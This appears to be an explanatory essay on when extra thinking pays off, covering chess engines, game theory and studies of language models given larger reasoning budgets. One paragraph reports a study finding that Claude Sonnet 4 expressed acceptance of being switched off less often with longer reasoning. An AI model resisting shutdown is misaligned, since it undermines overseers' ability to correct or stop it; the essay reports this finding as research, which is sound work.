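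A match score can also stay the same while the mix of wins, draws and losses changes. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in early 2018, Stockfish won 20 games, drew 78 and lost 2. In the 2026 final, it won 41, drew 36 and lost 23, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Both scores are 59 to 41, a gap of 63 rating points. The organisers now choose starting positions to avoid draws, so the side with the better position wins more often, whichever engine is playing it.

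Draws have also become more common in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and can consult engines. Records from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, show that 26% of games in the first world championship final, in 1950–53, were draws, compared with 93% in the 2017–19 final. In the 2020–22 final, only 17 of 136 games had a winner, and one player lost 13 of those. In *Not all draws are the same*, the correspondence grandmaster Nickel (2025) puts the share of draws at about 98% in many tournaments and describes a trial of a new scoring system that separates players by giving unequal points for some draws.

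Draws have also increased in ordinary tournament chess, where players can use engines only to prepare. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) notes that the increase followed the release of Stockfish 12, a free engine about 130 points stronger than the previous version. Stockfish 12 came out while Covid had interrupted tournaments, and the study has no data on who used it, so other changes in how people prepared could be responsible. If engines are the cause, rivals would have cancelled out each other's gains, since everyone could download the same one.

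### How large a handicap skill can overcome

Ordinary games can't be used to measure how far the best chess engines are ahead of humans, because the measurement would require a human to win or draw some of them. The Stockfish team calls rating its engine on the human scale "an almost impossible task". An older way to compare very unequal players is to remove some of the stronger player's pieces before the game, which chess players call giving odds.

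Volunteers have adapted the engine Leela Chess Zero to play with missing pieces. In November 2025, players at a club in Jerusalem faced it in slow games for prize money, mostly with Leela missing a rook. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports the results of these games and of earlier fast games against grandmasters ranked in the world's top 50. *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) covers a match with the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize for beating Leela over at least 30 games in which it started without its queen and the human without a knight.

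| What Leela gave up | Time per player | Opponents | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 83% of 18 games |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Top-50 grandmasters | 75% of 59 games |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Club players to international masters | 71% of 31 games |
| Two knights | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Weaker club players and juniors | 50% of 5 games |
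| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 41% of 34 games |

Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, was the only person to win the prize. None of the other grandmasters who tried came close.

Leela's score in the slow games it started without a rook corresponds to a rating of 2321, roughly that of a strong club master. It was playing up to 12 games at once on one home computer and used far less time than its opponents. According to Lichess's automatic analysis, every human who won played with at least 97% accuracy. Leela's developers estimate that in slow games it would be an even match for an international master rated about 2400 if it started without a rook, and for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 if it started without a knight.

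In the fast rook games, Leela's results corresponded to a rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in the slow games. The difference comes mostly from the humans, who play much better with more time. In a 60-move game, the fast limit gives each player five minutes and the slow limit gives two hours, 24 times as long. If the extra time is worth 600 points, each doubling of a human's thinking time is worth about 130, close to what Fruit gained in the engine tests. This estimate is rough because different people played the fast and slow games.

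More search helps Leela give odds only up to a point. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that with the usual search method, Leela played best with a limit of about 800 positions per move when it started without its queen, 10,000 without a rook and 20,000 without a knight. Beyond that, it began to play as an engine would in a normal game, which works less well with a piece missing. An ordinary search assumes the opponent will find the best reply, so it undervalues traps that a human might fall into. The grandmaster Sadler explains that a player giving odds often has to accept an even worse position to create winning chances. A new search method made better use of extra computing and raised Leela's rating against humans online by 150 points.

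### Why chess rewards thinking so well

Leela can overcome a missing rook partly because a chess game gives it many chances to outplay its opponent. Defeating it in the queen-for-knight games took more than 70 moves on average, and a human could lose a winning position through a few mistakes. A trader who acts once on a piece of news doesn't get repeated chances to outplay the other side.

A chess program can also find out exactly what each move would do without making it. It can test millions of continuations before it moves, whereas a laboratory with instant AI reasoning may still have to wait four months for its experiments. The program can practise against itself under the same rules it will face in a match, so only computing limits its experience.

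The engine's opponent has few ways to use an advantage except by playing well. A person who starts a rook ahead can't call for help, hide a piece or change the rules, and can't claim the win until the engine resigns or is checkmated. In most conflicts outside board games, someone that far ahead could use the lead before a cleverer opponent had the equivalent of 70 moves to recover.

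## When out-thinking an opponent does not help

In many games, the best choice depends on how much thinking the other players have done, and a player can lose by reasoning too far. By contrast, a chess move that forces checkmate works however well the opponent thinks.

Suppose each member of a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random picks would average 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and one who expects everyone else to pick 22 picks 15. Repeating this reasoning eventually leads to 0. But if the others pick 33, the target is 22, so a player who picks 0 misses by 22 and loses to everyone who picked 33, since they miss by only 11.

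*Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) reports that in experiments with unfamiliar games, most people think one or two steps ahead and very few think three or more. In a game where players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins, if half the group guesses 33 and half guesses 22, the target is about 18. Someone who thinks ten steps ahead guesses 1 and does worse than the people who thought one step ahead and guessed 33. To win, a player needs a good estimate of how many steps ahead the others will think, and logic alone can't supply one.

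### Being right without being smart

Stahl (1993), in *Evolution of Smartn Players*, used a mathematical model to test whether evolution favours smarter players, as it should if they win more often. In the model, a large population repeatedly plays the same two-player game. "Dumb" players always make the same choice. Smart players know how common the less smart types are and what they do, and choose accordingly. The types that earn more in the game multiply faster.

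In games where careful reasoning leads to a single answer, most kinds of dumb player die out. But dumb players who happen to be born with the right answer survive, because they act exactly as smart players do and get the same payoff. Stahl concluded that "being right is just as good as being smart". If smartness itself also reduces a player's payoff, there is a limit to how smart a surviving player can be.

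But the game in Stahl's model never changes. Like learning in fruit flies, the ability to work out the right choice is more useful when the right choice varies. Stahl anticipated this objection. With ten different games and two choices in each, there are 1,024 possible sets of fixed answers, and a dumb player born with the one that is right in every game would do as well as a smart player. With 100 games, there are about 10³⁰ sets, so a population is very unlikely to contain the right one. Stahl thought that dumb players might still survive by sorting games into a few broad kinds and having an answer for each.

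*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2016) showed that naive players lose to sophisticated ones if new situations keep arriving at a suitable rate. In the simplest version of the model, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then chooses between the two outcomes on that side, so the first player needs to predict what the second will do. Naive players treat each new combination of outcomes as a fresh problem and consider only their own payoffs. Sophisticated players watch which outcomes the second player prefers and use that knowledge in games they have never seen.

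With 20 outcomes, a sophisticated player has to learn preferences over 190 pairs, while a naive player has to learn 160,000 different games. A 21st outcome adds only 20 pairs but more than 34,000 games. If the players have 1,000 rounds before the next outcome arrives, the sophisticated ones will learn nearly all the new preferences, while the naive ones will have met only a small fraction of the new games. Robalino and Robson proved that under these conditions the most sophisticated type eventually takes over the population, even if sophistication carries a small penalty.

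Stahl's result therefore reverses if we assume that players keep meeting new games in which their old knowledge about opponents still applies. But if new outcomes arrive too quickly, nobody can learn the preferences in time. If they arrive very slowly, naive players can learn each game separately, and even a small penalty for sophistication might give them the advantage. *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* also found in simulated tournaments that players who inferred others' beliefs and desires had a clear advantage when the game varied, while simple rules that respond only to an opponent's last action did very badly.

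Some games don't reward deeper thinking even when players have never seen them before. Mohlin's model also matches players at random, but the players differ in how many steps ahead they think, and deeper thinking carries no penalty. Suppose drivers choose between two roads, and each road gets slower as more drivers use it. Once both roads are equally slow, a driver who can predict everyone else's choice gets home no sooner than one who can't. In games like this, shallow and deep thinkers can coexist indefinitely. The deepest thinkers do take over in some games where each choice can be beaten by one that takes slightly more reasoning, if players can't tell how deeply their opponents think. The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (2012), also concludes that shallower thinkers survive alongside deeper ones under plausible conditions.

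### When a longer memory gains nothing

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments for computer programs that played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Tit-for-tat won both tournaments, although it was one of the simplest programs entered. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It can never score more than its opponent in a match, but it did well overall because it cooperated with so many programs, while craftier ones often provoked each other into long runs of defection. Poundstone writes in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* that the usual lesson was "Don't be too clever, don't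 be unfair".

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that a long memory gives no advantage against an opponent with a short one, if the two play the same game indefinitely and the opponent's strategy stays fixed. Whatever the player with the long memory does, some strategy with a memory as short as the opponent's would earn exactly the same average score against that opponent.

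Suppose the opponent remembers only the last round. After a round in which both cooperated, a program with a long memory looks back over the last 1,000 rounds. It cooperates 90% of the time if the opponent has mostly been reliable and 50% of the time if not, and these two cases are equally common. The opponent can't respond to the difference, because it has forgotten everything before the last round. A program that simply cooperates 70% of the time after mutual cooperation would therefore earn the same. In general, the equivalent short-memory strategy is an average:

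chance of cooperating after a given last round = sum over all older histories of (how often that history precedes such a round) × (chance of cooperating after that history)

Press and Dyson contrast the repeated prisoner's dilemma with bridge. In bridge, remembering every card helps because the cards already played affect which ones are left. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every round offers the same choices and payoffs.

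The theorem shows that a good short-memory strategy exists, but a player still has to find it. A long memory could help, for instance by revealing what kind of opponent the player is facing. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the search can be small once the opponent's strategy is known. If the opponent responds only to a player's last two moves, one of 16 simple strategies is always a best reply, and each of them requires the player to remember only its own last two moves.

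Memory is more useful in a population whose strategies evolve. In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2016) simulated populations of ten players in which both strategies and memory length could change. In two-player games, defectors were more common at first, but longer memories spread and cooperators took over. The average payoff rose five- to tenfold. Even when memory carried a substantial penalty, players evolved to remember more than one round.

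This doesn't contradict the theorem. Mutations produce strategies by chance, and those with longer memories are more likely to be good at punishing an opponent who defects only occasionally, so on average they are better at displacing existing strategies. An equally good short-memory strategy may exist, but mutation may not have produced it yet. The benefit nearly disappeared when all ten played together. After 50,000 generations, players remembered only about two rounds, and defection was still more common than cooperation. Glynatsi and colleagues also found that longer memory increased cooperation in simulated populations.

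A small penalty for complexity can undermine even a strategy as simple as tit-for-tat. In 1988 the economists Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein modelled players as simple machines and measured complexity by the number of internal states a machine needs. Tit-for-tat needs two, one for cooperating and one for retaliating. When two such machines meet, neither ever retaliates, so either player could reduce the penalty by switching to a machine that always cooperates. But then the other player would do better to defect every time. In this model, a machine's ability to retaliate lasts only if the machine uses it during play.

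### The advantage of being unable to reconsider

Press and Dyson also found strategies that force an opponent to accept an unfair share. In one example, a player cooperates 85% of the time after both cooperated, 50% after only the opponent defected, 27% after only the player defected, and never after both defected. Whatever the opponent does, the player's average score will exceed 1 point by three times as much as the opponent's does.

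The extortionist's opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 1.91 points a round and the extortionist 3.73. If the opponent always defects, both get 1. An opponent that only tries to raise its own score will therefore end up cooperating. One that thinks about the extortionist's motives might refuse, in the hope of being offered better terms. Refusing loses the opponent 0.91 points a round, but it loses the extortionist 2.73.

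Refusing can work only if the extortionist might change strategy. Press and Dyson imagine an extortionist who sets the strategy running and goes to lunch. The opponent can't persuade or punish someone who isn't there, so its best option is to cooperate. The absent player therefore does better than one who stays and might be persuaded to accept a fairer split. But if both players use this strategy, each must score three times as far above 1 as the other. That is possible only if both score exactly 1, so two extortionists do much worse than two ordinary cooperators.

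Shallow thinking can give a player the same advantage, as in the traveler's dilemma, a game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars from 0 to 7. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that amount plus $1.50, and the other receives it minus $1.50. Naming one dollar less than the opponent is always best, so two players who reason this through end up at $0.

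Suppose a shallow thinker always names $5, and a deeper thinker knows it. The deeper thinker names $4 and gets $5.50, while the shallow thinker gets $2.50. But two deep thinkers who recognise each other get nothing, so when most of the population thinks deeply, a shallow thinker earns more than the others. Mohlin found that shallow and deep thinkers can coexist in this game when the deeper ones can recognise the shallower ones. When they can't, the deepest thinkers take over, because they no longer adjust their choices to suit a shallow opponent.

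In both games, the advantage depends on the other player learning about the commitment and adapting to it. If the opponent doesn't know that a player can't reconsider, that player may end up with a bad result. Similarly, in a price negotiation, a buyer who can't raise an offer may get a better deal if the seller knows it.

### Reasoning models in cooperation games

Researchers have tested whether language models cooperate less when they reason more. A common test is the public goods game, in which each player can keep some money or put it into a shared pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing.

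Suppose four players have $100 each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally. A player who contributes $100 gets $50 back, losing $50, while the other three players gain $50 each. If everyone contributes $100, each player finishes with $200, compared with $100 if nobody does. In a single game, a player who cares only about their own money should contribute nothing.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models from four companies in this game and in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, running each test 100 times.

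| Models without and with extended reasoning | Cooperated in public goods game: without → with | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (Google) | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% |

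Reasoning reduced cooperation in every pair, but only slightly for Claude. The other pairs are separate models whose training may have differed in other ways. To test reasoning on its own, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o break the decision into steps. It cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time with 15 steps. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". The drop may therefore be due partly to the values written into the steps, as well as to the amount of reasoning.

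Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. Groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its contributions, but GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on. In groups with two of each model, cooperation started at about 58% and fell below 50%. As in the $100 contest, choices that benefited one player reduced the total for everyone.

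In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues used a longer game, in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy could contribute up to 20 tokens to a pot that grew by 60%. Each copy also chose whether to join a group whose members could spend a token to reward another member with one token or punish them by taking three away. If everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, each copy would earn 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

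| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 43.5 |
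| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model, but the two groups' earnings overlapped. GPT-4o mini earned less than o1-preview and o3-mini at low effort, despite contributing over 50% more. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run, so chance could have affected them a good deal.

More reasoning didn't always reduce contributions either. With more effort, o3-mini contributed more but earned less, probably because it also punished more. It used about one punishment for every five rewards at low effort and nearly nine for every ten at high effort. A reward moves a token from one player to another, while a punishment takes four tokens in total from the two players. People in an earlier version of the experiment punished more often than they rewarded, yet contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

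All these models date from early 2025 or before, so today's may behave differently. The results also depend on which goal the models adopt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave them none, leaving open whether a model should maximise its own tokens or the group's. o1-mini explained that it contributed nothing because this would maximise its own payoff in that round, which was correct. A model with the goal of maximising the group's payoff could use the same reasoning to conclude that everyone should contribute.

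## Language models given more time to reason

Most tests of AI reasoning involve no opponent. A model gets problems with known answers, and researchers count how many it solves. They can then increase its inference compute, the computing a trained model uses when it answers or acts, and see how much the score improves.

### Four ways to spend computing on an answer

A model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Each step can build on earlier steps or correct them. But nothing outside the model shows whether a step is right, so a mistake can carry through to the end.

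Repeated attempts work well when something can check them, such as tests that show whether a computer program works. If each attempt succeeds 40% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³).

When there is no way to check its answers, a model can make several attempts in parallel and take a vote. Voting helps only if the model is usually right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model makes three attempts. If each attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

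A model can also work for a long time with tools, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. This takes far more tokens, because the model usually rereads its earlier work before each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a model that takes 100 steps reads about 5 million tokens in total.

Researchers studied these methods before reasoning models became common. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues argued that extra inference compute can improve results more than using a larger model, and Bradley Brown and colleagues studied what happens when a model attempts the same problem many times. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also covers tree search, in which a model explores several possible next steps, as a chess program does.

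### Larger budgets on seven tests

Researchers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' scores improve when those limits rise. Most of the team works at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models.

The main experiment used three models from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model tried every task ten times. In five runs, it received only confirmation that the system had saved its answer. In the other five, it received feedback on whether each answer was right or, on the medical test, how many points the answer had earned.

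A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and after each one it was prompted to improve the answer or try something different. Runs with feedback ended at the first fully correct answer. Any run also ended when the tokens ran out or a separate AI model judged that three answers in a row were the same. When a run's text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary.

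The table shows the average gain in score when the limit rose from the top of the usual range to the expanded one. The last column converts each gain to a common scale:

gain per tenfold rise = gain / log₁₀(expanded limit / usual limit)

| Test | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Expanded limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
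| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small because its limit rose by only 37%. At that rate, a tenfold rise would add about 9 points, though this is a rough estimate because it extrapolates so far. The figures for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench are also uncertain, because the paper describes their usual limits as output tokens in one place and total tokens in another.

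The numbers after ± show the spread between models, which was almost as large as the average gain on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving 1.4 more problems. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that newer models may have seen some of these problems in training.

The other two tests covered computer security and used data from earlier experiments in which models always received feedback. The first had 71 short hacking challenges with a limit of 50 million tokens each. The second, The Last Ones, simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. Scores were still rising at the limit for all ten models on the hacking challenges and for three of the five models on The Last Ones.

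### How much a problem is worth thinking about

The stopping rule turns these gains into a budget. If each tenfold rise in spending adds 11.7 percentage points to the chance of success, the best amount to spend on a problem worth V dollars is:

V × 0.117 / ln 10 ≈ 0.051 × V

Suppose a million tokens cost $1. Raising the limit from the usual one million tokens to the expanded limit of about ten million then costs another $9. This adds about $2.30 to the expected payoff on a mathematics problem worth $20, but about $23 on one worth $200. The $20 problem therefore justifies spending about $1, and the $200 problem about $10.

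Extra tokens are much harder to justify on SWE-Bench Pro. Going from 16 million tokens to 30 million would cost another $14 and raise the chance of success by 0.27 percentage points, so the repair would have to be worth about $5,200 to justify the expense. For a repair worth that much, a human engineer may be the better choice.

These sums assume that every run uses its whole budget, which makes the larger limits look more expensive than they are. With feedback, 65% of FrontierMath runs ended with a correct answer and 30% ended because the model kept repeating itself. Only 5% used all 10 million tokens.

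The choice of model can change the best budget even more. If a model gains 11 points less than average from a tenfold increase in budget, the best budget for the $200 problem is about 60 cents. If it gains 11 points more, the best budget is about $20, assuming its score keeps rising past the expanded limit.

### Why feedback matters

Submitting more than one answer raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three tests, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded.

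Feedback didn't help models find the right answer in fewer tries. On Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, successful runs took slightly more tries with feedback than without it. Feedback probably helped by keeping models searching when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer. It may matter less on FrontierMath and TerminalBench because models can use tools there to test their own work. That can't be the whole explanation, because models had tools on SWE-Bench Pro too.

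The gains in the table overstate what a user would get without feedback. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later submitted a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

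McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded, so these results also depend on having a way to recognise the right answer.

| Test | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
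| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

Splitting the token budget across several attempts helped most on the two tests that need only a written answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts did better than one once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the total budget had to be at least 9 million tokens for ten attempts to do better, since an attempt with too few tokens may end before the model has made much progress.

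The HealthBench result is probably too high. An AI model graded the answers, and when McFadyen and colleagues compared its scores with those of two stronger models that agreed with each other, 17% of its scores were more than 0.2 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the best of ten attempts favours those scored too high. This bias remains even if, as they argue, the errors average out overall because a similar share of scores were too low. If the errors were independent, 84% of sets of ten would include at least one score more than 0.2 too high.

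### Why newer models gain more from large budgets

Newer models solved a wider range of tasks on all six tests on which McFadyen and colleagues compared them, and solved them more consistently on every test except HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4, levelled off early, while most later models kept improving at larger budgets.

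A large budget is useful only if the model can still make progress late in a run. Suppose a task has 200 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 13% of such tasks, while one that is right 99.9% of the time will finish 82%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore make a big difference on the long tasks that need large budgets.

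*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared the best models from successive half-year periods and found a similar pattern. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and generally kept improving for longer before levelling off. However, the gain from each extra token showed no consistent trend across periods, and returns diminished in every period. Because the comparison covers different models at different budgets, it is weaker evidence than testing the same model at several budgets.

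More inference compute can partly make up for less training. To score 70% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed roughly 111,000 tokens. The best models trained with a tenth as many operations needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The ratio was almost the same in Hex, where models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 15 times as much inference compute to perform equally well.

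How much a larger model gains from extra reasoning, compared with a smaller one, varies a lot between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much computing power as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the tasks were already within its ability.

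### When a plateau comes from the test

A model's score can level off even when more thinking might still help. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, but almost none of the runs used the 10 million available. Without feedback, every run ended because the model kept giving the same answer. The test therefore shows that these models ran out of new answers under a simple procedure, but not what they could have done with 10 million tokens of useful work.

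The same rule ended 94% of FrontierMath runs without feedback and 98% of those on Humanity's Last Exam. Stopping repetitive runs saves money, but a different prompt or way of organising the work might have led the model to try something new. Time limits, step limits and poor summaries of earlier work can also flatten a curve.

Models can also level off for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have stopped improving because it couldn't get past the harder steps. Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of them, so it had little left to gain. In chess, draws hide the benefits of extra computing in a similar way.

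### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one, a model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then reads irrelevant statements about probability, and must calculate how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time without extended reasoning but only 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. When the distractions were computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

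The models' written reasoning suggests why. They tended to look for a use for every piece of information in the question. They sometimes considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractions and got the question wrong.

Familiar wording caused a related mistake. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles, such as one that mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. Accuracy on these questions tended to improve when distractions were added, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

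In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to actual grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well. Showing the model examples of other students with their grades largely solved the problem.

These experiments are most convincing where the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. They also let models choose how long to reason and sampled five answers to each question. All the models then did worse on logic puzzles when they reasoned for longer. But a model may reason for longer because it is already stuck, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the failure. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning, the results on these puzzles were mixed, and Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered.

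The effect also varied between models. OpenAI's o3 was largely unaffected by the mathematical distractions when the researchers set its reasoning budget, and it did better with more reasoning when the distraction was code. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so their results show that longer reasoning can do harm but not that it usually does.

Longer reasoning can change a model's stated preferences too. When asked how it would feel about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave accepting answers 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with much more. For o3, the share rose from 72% to 76%. Results on most of the other safety questions changed little or were too noisy to interpret.

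### How often models abandon correct answers

*When More Thinking Hurts*, by Zhou, Ling and colleagues, tested models on 60 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. If a model tried to finish early, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and they made it answer when it reached the token limit. The stronger of their two models scored 28.2% with 500 tokens, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. On a separate set of problems graded by difficulty, the best token budget ranged from about 1,000 for the easiest to 7,500 for the hardest.

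The study examined 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong. In about two thirds, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one case, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then raised the possibility that it had counted some twice and changed its answer to 198. In another fifth of the cases, it tried a different method and made a mistake. In the rest, the reasoning became repetitive and unfocused.

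Their count of how often this happened can't be right as published. It shows 79 right answers becoming wrong and only 24 wrong answers becoming right between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, a net loss of 55. But the model had only about 33 right answers to lose, and its accuracy fell by less than one point. The accuracy figures are probably more reliable, and they show a long rise followed by a very small fall.

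Caldarella and colleagues found that models abandoned right answers much more often. Two models tested on text-only problems reached a right answer and then finished with a wrong one on 20–22% of GPQA questions and 33% of AIME problems. They also had an AI model classify 4,842 such failures on questions with images. Most came from misreading the image or faulty logic, and arithmetic was never the most common cause.

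Zhou, Rong and Lin argue in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) that lasting harm is much rarer. They found 379 points at which a small model had a right answer partway through its reasoning, and had it continue four times from each point. The model finished with a wrong answer in 3.6% of these continuations. At 348 of the points it kept the right answer all four times, so most of the wrong answers came from a few problems.

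Abandoned answers were counted differently in the two studies. Caldarella and colleagues checked the answer after every step, and one of their models averaged more than 370 steps per AIME solution. An answer that was right only briefly would count as abandoned. Zhou, Rong and Lin checked every 512 tokens and counted only right answers that appeared within the first 2,048 tokens. The tests also differed in difficulty, so neither rate applies to reasoning in general.

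Zhou, Rong and Lin also explain how accuracy can seem to fall even when no answer gets worse. Suppose a model is working on 100 problems and its current answers are right on 70 of them. It then finishes 50 easy problems, all correctly. Its current answers are right on 20 of the remaining 50, and further reasoning raises that to 25. Accuracy on unfinished problems has fallen from 70% to 50%, even though the total number of correct answers has risen from 70 to 75.

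They found this pattern in a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on unfinished problems fell by 4.4 points. Its accuracy on the problems that stayed unfinished rose by 20.0 points, but easier problems left the group, which lowered the average by 24.4 points. Wherever accuracy fell in the six models they tested, the change in which problems remained accounted for the fall.

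The same effect could explain why *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily with length across 960 solutions from a small model. It can't explain the drop from 55.8% to 54.9% in *When More Thinking Hurts*, because the model reasoned for the same length on every problem. But that drop is small, and it came after the researchers repeatedly stopped the model from finishing.

### What stopping early recovers

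In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a perfect stopping rule could gain. They cut off the reasoning of six open models at many points and had each model answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy first reached its peak, and the final answers were 9.0 points less accurate than those at the peak.

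Zhou, Rong and Lin estimated that perfect stopping would add only 1.8 points for one model and 2.5 for another on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Guan and colleagues found a gap of just 1.8 points on MATH-500, but 12.4 on programming problems and 17.0 on GPQA. GPQA is multiple-choice, so more of its gap may be due to luck.

The larger gaps are probably overestimates. With 16 answers from each stopping point, the measured accuracy can easily be 12 points too high or too low. An average chain of reasoning had about 32 stopping points, and the one with the highest measured accuracy will often be one that scored too high by chance.

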